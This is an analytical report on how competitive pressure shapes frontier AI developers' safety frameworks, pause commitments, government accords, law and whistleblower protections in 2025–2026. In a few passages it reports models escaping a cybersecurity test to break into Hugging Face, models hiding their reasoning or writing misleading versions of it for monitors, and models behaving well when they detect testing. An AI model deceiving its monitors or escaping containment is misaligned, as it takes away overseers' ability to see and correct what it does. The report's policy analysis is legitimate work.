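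At OpenAI, staff write one report on whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and another on its safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board can overrule them.

At both companies, the executives responsible for the commercial schedule normally also make the final decision on safety. The US Navy's SUBSAFE program separated these roles. The companies' boards have real power, but they depend on managers for information, as NASA's senior officials did before the Challenger disaster.

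OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators. These evaluators should be better placed to spot a bad decision, but the companies still make the decisions.

### If a competitor goes first

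In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, and it would announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

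OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met these conditions, and the last one allows it to weaken its safeguards a lot. If its safeguards stopped 95% of attempts to misuse a model and the competitor's stopped 20%, OpenAI could let its own fall to 30% and still be more protective than the competitor. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but it becomes easier to meet once the competitor's model is available, because OpenAI can argue that attackers would use that model instead.

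Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew criticism, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted online, argues that the framework was not much of a commitment anyway, and notes that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to a model at the Critical level.

OpenAI reached that level the following year. On 1 September 2026, two days before releasing Astra, it confirmed that Astra was its first Critical model and needed stronger safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was already rewriting the framework by then. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published later in September, argues that developers should have to document their safety case before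 continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would move the review from the end of development to the middle, but OpenAI was still working on rules to put it into practice.

Google DeepMind and Meta also took competitors into account in the frameworks they published in February 2025. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of some protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, since some safeguards do little for society unless everyone has them. Meta reserved its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival had already released a model with the same ability, Meta could argue that its own was not unique. xAI's framework of August 2025 required models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions. A numerical limit like this doesn't depend on how competitors behave, although the company can still change it.

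### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic used to have a stricter rule, which applied whatever competitors did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. The original 2023 policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, accepted that this could mean temporarily pausing training.

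Anthropic removed this commitment on 24 February 2026. It argued that the danger to society depends on every developer. It said that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Semafor reports that one executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

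The company now distinguishes between what it plans to do regardless of its competitors and what it thinks the whole industry should do. An appendix to the current policy adds promises that depend on competitors. Most concern "highly capable" models, which are those that cross a threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it loses its lead |
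| All competitors with such models, or close to having them, have strong safety measures | To delay as needed until its own measures are at least as good |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor is close and has weak safeguards | Nothing specific |

The appendix covers only the first three situations. Anthropic has not promised to delay in the fourth, which is the one people usually have in mind when they worry about a race. The promise that applies when Anthropic is in the lead also ends if it loses that lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, too, the leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks.

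Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that the company can still choose to pause. Both the board and the Trust must approve a decision to go ahead if a major reason for it is the argument that Anthropic's models add little to a danger others are already creating. Anthropic must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'. An extra check is sensible here because the argument is tempting and every developer can make it at once.

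The February change is unusually direct evidence that competition altered a safety rule, because Anthropic itself gave competition as a reason. Anthropic had also found fixed lists of safeguards for future models too rigid, and it may have preferred blaming competitors to admitting that it might not meet its own standard. The change affected a promise about the future rather than a particular test or safeguard. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused and others raced on without strong protections, had not yet arisen. Later in 2026, it paused some of its work several times without the old rule in place.

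Critics reply that a promise to pause matters most when competitors are moving fast, so dropping it for that reason defeats its purpose. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model also suggests that if a firm's convincing promise to go slower would lead competitors to slow down, the firm loses that influence by dropping the promise. Anthropic's promise was probably never that convincing, though, because the company could rewrite the policy.

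### November 2026

The new policy soon faced a difficult case when Anthropic announced on 10 November, in a filing for its planned stock market listing, that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The company counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and if automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase.

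*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic based its November decision on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. METR had reviewed an unredacted report from August and calculated that AI progress was already 1.97 times as fast as before. It thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved leaned against this. The forecasts behind the November decision are not public, so outsiders can't check it.

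Meeting the threshold probably did not oblige Anthropic to slow down. Its promise to delay as the leader applies only when no competitor is close, and OpenAI was automating its research too. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that by mid-August OpenAI's research agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labor. Anthropic's other promise to delay applies only if it has strong evidence that all close competitors have the danger under control.

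Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that in November the Future of Life Institute and Tegmark criticized Anthropic for racing toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over much of the work of building their successors. The institute's statement called the race "reckless", and the institute presented it as coming from leading figures.

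Anthropic itself had warned in June that AI might be close to building its own successors without meaningful human oversight, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The criticism is therefore right that the company's strategy conflicts with its warnings, but it does not show that Anthropic is less safe than its competitors, some of which never promised as much.

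Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the strategy as a "Race to the Top". He argues that a leading company that behaves responsibly attracts talented staff and customers, and that competitors then copy its practices to win them back. Amodei (2026) admits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, but he has a stake in that conclusion.

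Amodei used this essay, published on 30 November, to announce that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). He presented the company's steps as voluntary. Keeping to the pause while competitors release new models would be better evidence of restraint than any wording in Anthropic's policy. During the pause, the company can still train models and use them internally.

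### Calls for a common pace

Many people at AI companies want a slowdown but don't think one company can manage it alone. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. It did not offer to pause alone, which it thought would only change who was leading (Quartz, 2026). A pause would require several well-funded labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic noted that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. OpenAI put more emphasis on elected governments, which it said must ultimately set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

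The following month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

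The signers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios. Many of them work under that pressure, so their statement is better evidence of it than most outside accounts. But they called for tools that don't exist yet, which requires little of companies in the meantime.

Pachocki went further in September. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared standards, and wanted outside auditors, governments and international bodies to enforce the companies' frameworks. But he also saw a reason to keep going, because the world may need much smarter models to defend itself against dangerous AI. Kahn calls this reasoning circular. A company could reconcile the two positions by training models only as fast as it can monitor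 them, but it could also use the need for defenses as an excuse to hurry.

Amodei's proposals became more demanding over the year. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called for compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models. The government could block those that posed unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research. He compared this to how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. The Boeing 737 MAX showed that such an agency also needs enough expertise to question what the manufacturer tells it. By November he also proposed legal limits on speed, to prevent AI from improving itself without adequate control. He still considered a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

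OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the industry needed to put competition aside to deal with safety, and hinted at a joint plan (Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's November essay, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards worked before passing each limit. OpenAI wanted the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but it left the exact limit open. It also argued that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground, and Anthropic had made a similar argument in February.

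Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body without government oversight by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body could keep each company from having to be careful alone, but only if its standards are binding and the members' main competitors join.

### Voluntary review and the Accord

On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary process for reviewing frontier models up to 30 days before release. The order rules out any compulsory license or permit. The White House decided not to publish the details of the process, so only participating companies would know them. Chris McGuire, a technology expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, called this decision "baffling" (Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

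A voluntary review does little about race pressure, because a company in a hurry can skip it while its more careful competitor waits. The government had already taken much tougher action. In June it used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market for several weeks, and it also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But officials acted case by case, which gave companies little idea what standard their next model would have to meet.

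On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia signed it, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

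1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models don't break into other systems.
2. A team inside the company checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems get fixed.

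Companies that follow the Accord would have more people checking their work, and a board committee would hear directly from the auditors instead of relying on managers. But the six companies already had several of the practices in place, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026).

The Accord has no penalties or limit on speed, and Gan's model predicts no slowdown from it. Trump called it "morally binding". The signers agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and left open the possibility of later laws. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

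### What the law requires

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* traces parts of the laws in California, New York and the European Union to the companies' frameworks.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. If they make a significant change, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must also report serious safety incidents, and the state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not set a minimum level of safety, so a developer could weaken its framework because of a competitor and still comply, as long as it published and explained the change.

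The law may also enforce a different framework from the better-known one. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it meets the legal requirements, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond them. Anthropic also covers legal requirements in separate documents. A company that breaks a promise made only in its voluntary policy may therefore not have broken this part of the law.

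New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, but it does not take effect until January 2027.

The European Union's AI Act goes further and requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Most developers follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Those that sign its safety chapter must write a safety framework, send it to the EU's AI Office and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They largely set their own standard of acceptable risk, but the European Commission can question their judgment. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or order a model off the European market. These duties still apply when a competitor is reckless.

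## What happens to staff who object at AI developers?

Employees usually learn about a dangerous model before regulators, customers or outside testers do. Many staff at the leading AI developers now publicly criticize their employers' approach to safety, some without resigning. Cases in which an objection forced a developer to stop something are harder to find.

### OpenAI in 2024

Speaking out was riskier in 2024, at least for people leaving OpenAI. The company asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it or reveal that they had made the promise. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that April, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

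In May 2024, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI's agreements with former employees barred them from criticizing the company and threatened their vested equity. Sam Altman apologized and said he had not known about the threat to equity, but Vox then reported that he had signed corporate documents allowing it. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within a week of the first story, it dropped the clause barring criticism and released most former employees from it. That summer, Anthropic admitted that some of its own severance agreements had barred criticism, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

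The agreements were a serious failure in how dissent was handled, but they are weak evidence of race pressure, because companies with no close rival also use such clauses to protect their reputations. They also make the earlier record harder to interpret, since former employees may have kept quiet about problems to protect their equity.

Jan Leike resigned in the same month. He had helped lead an OpenAI team looking for ways to control AI smarter than people, and OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), by the blogger paddo, quotes his statement that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

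OpenAI's leaders had heard Leike's objections but did not change the company's priorities as he wanted. After he left, the company broke up his team. He joined Anthropic within two weeks, so his criticism did not end his career. He blamed OpenAI's emphasis on products and did not name a rival. That emphasis may have come from competition or from the wish for revenue.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking. They also said ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because those laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, and many of the risks they feared came from legal conduct. They asked companies to stop using contracts to block criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous way to reach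 the board, regulators and independent experts, to support open criticism, and to protect employees who go public after other channels have failed.

### Reporting a danger that breaks no law

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024. Staff can use it to report suspected violations of the law, company policy or the Preparedness Framework, anonymously if they wish, and it forbids retaliation. Anthropic's 2025 safety policy let staff anonymously report possible breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the board if the complaint was about that officer. These channels can cover legal conduct that breaks the company's own rules, but they are less useful to staff who think the rules are too weak. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer also helps decide whether work can go ahead, and so may receive complaints about decisions he or she approved.

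California's frontier AI law, SB 53, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. These concerns can be violations of SB 53, including a developer's failure to follow the framework it publishes under the law, or lawful activities that pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and regularly tell senior officers and directors about the reports.

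The monthly update is closer to a duty to answer than most company promises are, but the company only has to describe what it is doing about the complaint. The threshold for complaints about lawful conduct is also high. Sayidali and colleagues put it at more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

If an OpenAI employee had predicted that the models in the July 2026 cybersecurity test would escape and break into Hugging Face, that warning alone might not have qualified under the catastrophe rule, because the break-in did not cause damage on the scale the rule covers. The employee would have had a better claim if OpenAI had also been breaking its published framework. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether existing law would protect such a warning to the government. Federal law protects government employees who report a "substantial and specific danger", but private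 employees generally have to point to particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most states other than New York protect only reports of lawbreaking.

The European Union's general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. They protect employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff. A company or authority that receives a report must normally respond within three months. People can go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. A report must concern a breach of the rules, but a developer's failure to reduce a serious risk may itself breach the AI Act. An employee in San Francisco could send information to Europe's AI Office, which has had an anonymous reporting tool since late 2025. However, European law would probably do little to stop an American employer from firing them.

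The main American proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced on 15 May 2025. It would forbid retaliation against people who tell regulators, law enforcement or Congress about a violation or a security weakness. The bill counts as a violation any failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, so an employee would not need to show that the company had broken another law. LawAI, a legal research institute, considers this the bill's most important feature.

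The Senate sent the bill to a committee. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. The amendment was still a proposal in August.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Does it reach lawful but risky conduct? |
|---|---|---|
| Company policies | The company's own staff | Yes, if the conduct breaks the company's rules |
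| California's SB 53 | Employees who assess or manage serious safety risks | Yes, if the danger is catastrophic |
| European Union rules | Employees, contractors, applicants and former staff | Only if it breaches or defeats the purpose of EU rules |
| Federal AI bill (not law as of August 2026) | Employees and contractors | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific |

Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would clearly protect an employee who posts a warning on social media. AIWI, an organization that supports AI whistleblowers, wants the federal bill to also protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or the danger is serious and imminent. It also wants a ban on confidentiality agreements that discourage reporting.

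Anthropic's stock market listing may give its staff further protection. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers employees of listed companies who report securities fraud or violations of securities rules. An employee who believed the company was misleading investors about a model's safety might qualify, but one who thought an honestly disclosed risk was too high probably would not.

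### Complaints that were not about a rival

Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. The timing makes it reasonable to suspect retaliation but doesn't prove it. Other employees who can't tell why she was fired may still keep their own objections to themselves. The account does not connect the dispute to a competitor.

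Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February and published his letter to colleagues. He listed achievements such as defenses against AI-assisted bioterrorism, and his last project was about how AI assistants could "make us less human". Gizmodo found it hard to tell exactly what had alarmed him. His letter is evidence of unease at the company, but it can't easily be read as a complaint about racing.

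Early in 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on how AI can be used. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its technology for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement Anthropic had turned down. The employees objected to particular uses of AI, not to rushed testing. But competition weakened their position, since a company that refuses a contract may lose it to a rival.

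### Complaints about the race

In January 2025, Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI a few months earlier, called the race to build AGI a very risky gamble. He argued that even if a lab wanted to be responsible, rivals could cut corners to catch up, which would push everyone to go faster. He did not identify a test that OpenAI had dropped because of this pressure.

Some people have made similar complaints while still employed. Axios reported that when staff from across the industry published the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July 2026, Leo Gao of OpenAI called for coordination to "slow down the race". Alex Zhao, a research scientist at the company, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

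The best-known objector is Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after about three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not taken the stakes to heart, and that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

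Coxon's account is good evidence of what people at Anthropic believed, but weaker evidence of changes in safety practice. In *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared it would, because he thought people under pressure to race have to cut corners or skip steps in oversight. He had been there for only four months and did not work on safety, so he could have missed something. He also thought there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. If he is right, part of the race pressure may rest on a mistaken view of rivals, as it did during the missile gap.

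Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he gave up money to speak, though he still had equity in OpenAI. He probably fell outside SB 53's special protections because his job was to make models more capable rather than manage their risks.

Evan Hubinger, a former colleague of Coxon's who leads Anthropic's alignment science, wrote that Coxon was right about how seriously staff took the danger. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said that the company had no plan clearly on track to make superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, another team leader and former colleague, wrote in a personal capacity that developers kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. He added that more senior employees tended to be more worried. These are personal judgments, but both men still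 worked at Anthropic and had little to gain from embarrassing it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", but they disagreed about the remedy. Coxon thought a temporary ban on making models more capable might be necessary, while Amodei had just written that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. paddo concluded that Amodei's agreement had "changed nothing". That was fair in mid-September, but Anthropic paused general releases of advanced models in November. There is no direct evidence that Coxon's resignation led to the pause.

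Coxon may have had more influence in Washington. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cites a report that Coxon's resignation was the main reason for a bipartisan safety bill that three senators were negotiating in September. A public resignation can draw attention that an internal complaint cannot, but the company loses someone who was willing to object.

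### Doubts about the strongest models

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates, who said the models had been difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some models had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

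Some sources thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to deploy future frontier models only internally. Several employees thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that its responsibility began in training, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It also said it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security. Neither company disputed in its reply that many employees had these doubts.

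Readers cannot check what Mills's anonymous sources had seen, how senior they were, or how many worked at either company. Some worked at neither. Worried employees may be more willing to talk to a reporter, and "many" could mean a small share of the staff. Some sources may have lost an internal argument and wanted outside support. But their broad concern fits what Hubinger and other named employees had already written, and Anthropic paused general releases six days later. It is therefore reasonable to believe that the concern was real and fairly widespread, but to be more cautious about the claim that some models may be impossible to control.

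Mills's account is weaker evidence about race pressure. Researchers and employees told her they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, but she does not quote them blaming a rival. A company without close competitors might also want to release an expensive model to please customers or investors.

The arguments inside the companies may also show that dissent is working. The engineers' objections on the night before the Challenger launch never reached the officials with final authority, whereas Anthropic's and OpenAI's leaders have publicly discussed many of their employees' fears. A company where nobody questioned such models would be more worrying. But specific warnings can still get lost, as an OpenAI team's did before the Hugging Face incident.

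Employees can also be heard without having the power to refuse, as Peurifoy found during his long campaign for safer nuclear weapons. A worried researcher at Anthropic or OpenAI can persuade colleagues, write to the board or resign, but the executives can still go ahead.

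## How far do the historical cases apply to AI developers?

Like managers in the older programs, managers at AI developers must decide whether a powerful system is safe enough while a rival builds its own. But some differences in their working conditions make race pressure harder to resist than it was for NASA or the Soviet missile forces, while others make it easier to resist.

### Customers, governments and staff

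Governments paid for the missile, space and nuclear programs. NASA could stop flying astronauts for twenty months after the Apollo 1 fire without losing customers, but an AI company that delays a model may quickly lose some to a rival. Customers may even dislike the safeguards. Dario Amodei has said that rivals sometimes try to win customers from Anthropic by pointing to its strict biological safeguards (Constantin 2026, *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*).

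The prospect of losing customers after an accident should encourage care, but it did not prevent the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

Outsiders can stop private companies more easily than state programs. No outside authority could have ordered the Soviet Union to take the R-16 off its launch pad, but the US government forced two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026. AI staff can also leave and speak more freely than people in secret weapons programs could. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition makes every leading developer invest too little in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. Benton was about to join METR, which tests such companies' models.

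Rivals may find AI harder to measure than planes or missiles because, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out, nobody can count it and tests of its abilities are imprecise. The missile gap scare arose even though people could count missiles, so a mistaken race over AI seems at least as likely. Companies can test each other's public models as soon as they come out, but not the stronger models they keep in-house.

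### Releases, copies and danger before launch

OpenAI had five launches in eleven weeks in late 2026. Frequent releases let a developer learn from real use, and delaying one of them is a smaller setback than missing a rare launch. But such a fast schedule leaves little time to test each model. A long run of releases without a disaster can also create false confidence, as the shuttle's safe returns did at NASA.

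Shuttle engineers could measure the burn damage to O-rings in recovered boosters. An AI model's faults may leave no such evidence, especially if the model behaves well because it detects that it is being tested.

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it or change its safeguards for every user, which is much easier than refitting thousands of nuclear weapons. The developer loses that advantage if someone steals or publishes the model's weights, the numbers set during training, because anyone with the weights can copy the model and the developer cannot recall the copies.

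An AI model can also do harm before it has a release date, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, so postponing a release does not remove the danger. A company can keep racing in private while appearing to hold back.

### No agreed standard and no accident board

In 1968 the Pentagon set a numerical limit on the chance that a nuclear weapon would produce a nuclear yield if its high explosive detonated at a single point. AI developers have no agreed limit on the chance that a model will escape control or help someone build a weapon. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that developers have set their own standards instead and justified them by invoking an arms race with China.

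Khlaaf and Myers West contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the American atomic bomb and later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought experts should estimate a technology's risks and democratic institutions should decide how much risk to accept. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of 100 deaths a year per million people, and a far stricter design target.

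Engineers rate protective systems by "safety integrity levels". A system at the lowest level fails between 1% and 10% of the times it is needed, and one at the highest level fails no more than 0.01% of the time. A model that narrowly failed to meet xAI's 2025 limit, by answering one in 20 restricted questions, would rank at the lowest level. This comparison is generous because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts.

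Khlaaf and Myers West also object to how developers use the term "safety case". In other industries, a safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. AI developers apply the term to broad claims, such as that a model will not cause a catastrophe, without saying what probability would be acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West fear that military buyers will mistake these claims for proof that a model meets defense standards.

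Khlaaf and Myers West are right that AI lacks agreed thresholds, but because it never had them, it is harder to show that race pressure weakened them. Their account of the Cold War is also too favorable. The emergency hydrogen bombs and the slow refits of older weapons show that officials sometimes put other goals ahead of safety. They also treated models causing harm on their own as speculative, which was easier to defend before the Hugging Face incident.

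The shuttle accidents led to official inquiries that obtained internal records and published detailed findings. METR investigated the Hugging Face incident, but it has no legal power to demand documents or testimony. This makes it harder to learn whether pressure from a deadline or a rival contributed to an AI accident. Inquiries into the older programs were not always independent or public, though. The Apollo 1 board had ties to NASA, and the Windscale report was kept secret.

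### Does racing make a country safer?

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues against the idea that a country should remove AI safety rules to win the race and restore them afterward, which it calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". This strategy makes sense only if the winner's lead lasts, safety rules slow development enough to matter, and winning brings more security than hasty deployment takes away.

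Abiri's evidence that leads are short includes a public chatbot ranking, in which the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Such rankings are weak evidence about dangerous abilities, but newer evidence also suggests that leads are short. Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February 2026. Constantin reports that by October, Anthropic said a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. That suggests a lead of about eight months in one dangerous skill.

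Even a short lead could matter if the leader's AI speeds up its own development. Abiri replies that early rules on chemical weapons and biotechnology gave lasting advantages to the countries that followed them. But those technologies could not help design their successors, so these cases are weak evidence about automated AI research.

Abiri cites American drug approvals to show that rules need not slow innovation. After Congress set deadlines and provided more money for reviews, the median review time fell from 26.6 to about 9.9 months. But Carpenter and colleagues found more safety problems among drugs approved just before their deadlines. Some AI safeguards do take time or computing power, such as OpenAI's two-week training halt and its new monitoring. Abiri is more convincing in arguing that good rules can save companies from unpredictable delays, and accepts that badly designed ones can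 be very expensive.

Abiri also points out that Chinese developers face rules of their own. Baidu waited about six months for a compulsory security assessment of its chatbot. American officials who assume that Chinese companies can release whatever they like may be making the same kind of mistake their predecessors made about the missile gap.

The claim that racing brings security is weakest when a rival can copy the result. If a country hurries to build a dangerous model and fails to protect it, its rival may get the same abilities without doing the work. The history of the W47 warhead also shows that a weapon built in a hurry can provide less security than its owner thinks. But neither point resolves what a careful developer should do when a less careful one is close behind.

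### The case for staying in front

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. His middle way is the "Race to the Top", which he has said works only if the company is at the frontier. The argument depends on several premises:

- Other developers will build powerful AI even if the careful one stops.
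- The careful developer really is safer than its rivals.
- Its success leads rivals and governments to adopt its practices.
- It will have enough of a lead to slow down when the danger is greatest, and will use it.
- Its own progress does not speed up the race so much that it cancels these benefits.

If Anthropic paused releases of new advanced models, other companies would probably carry on for a time, because several are close to the frontier. If they slowed down in response, that would count against the argument, because it would suggest that restraint has influence too.

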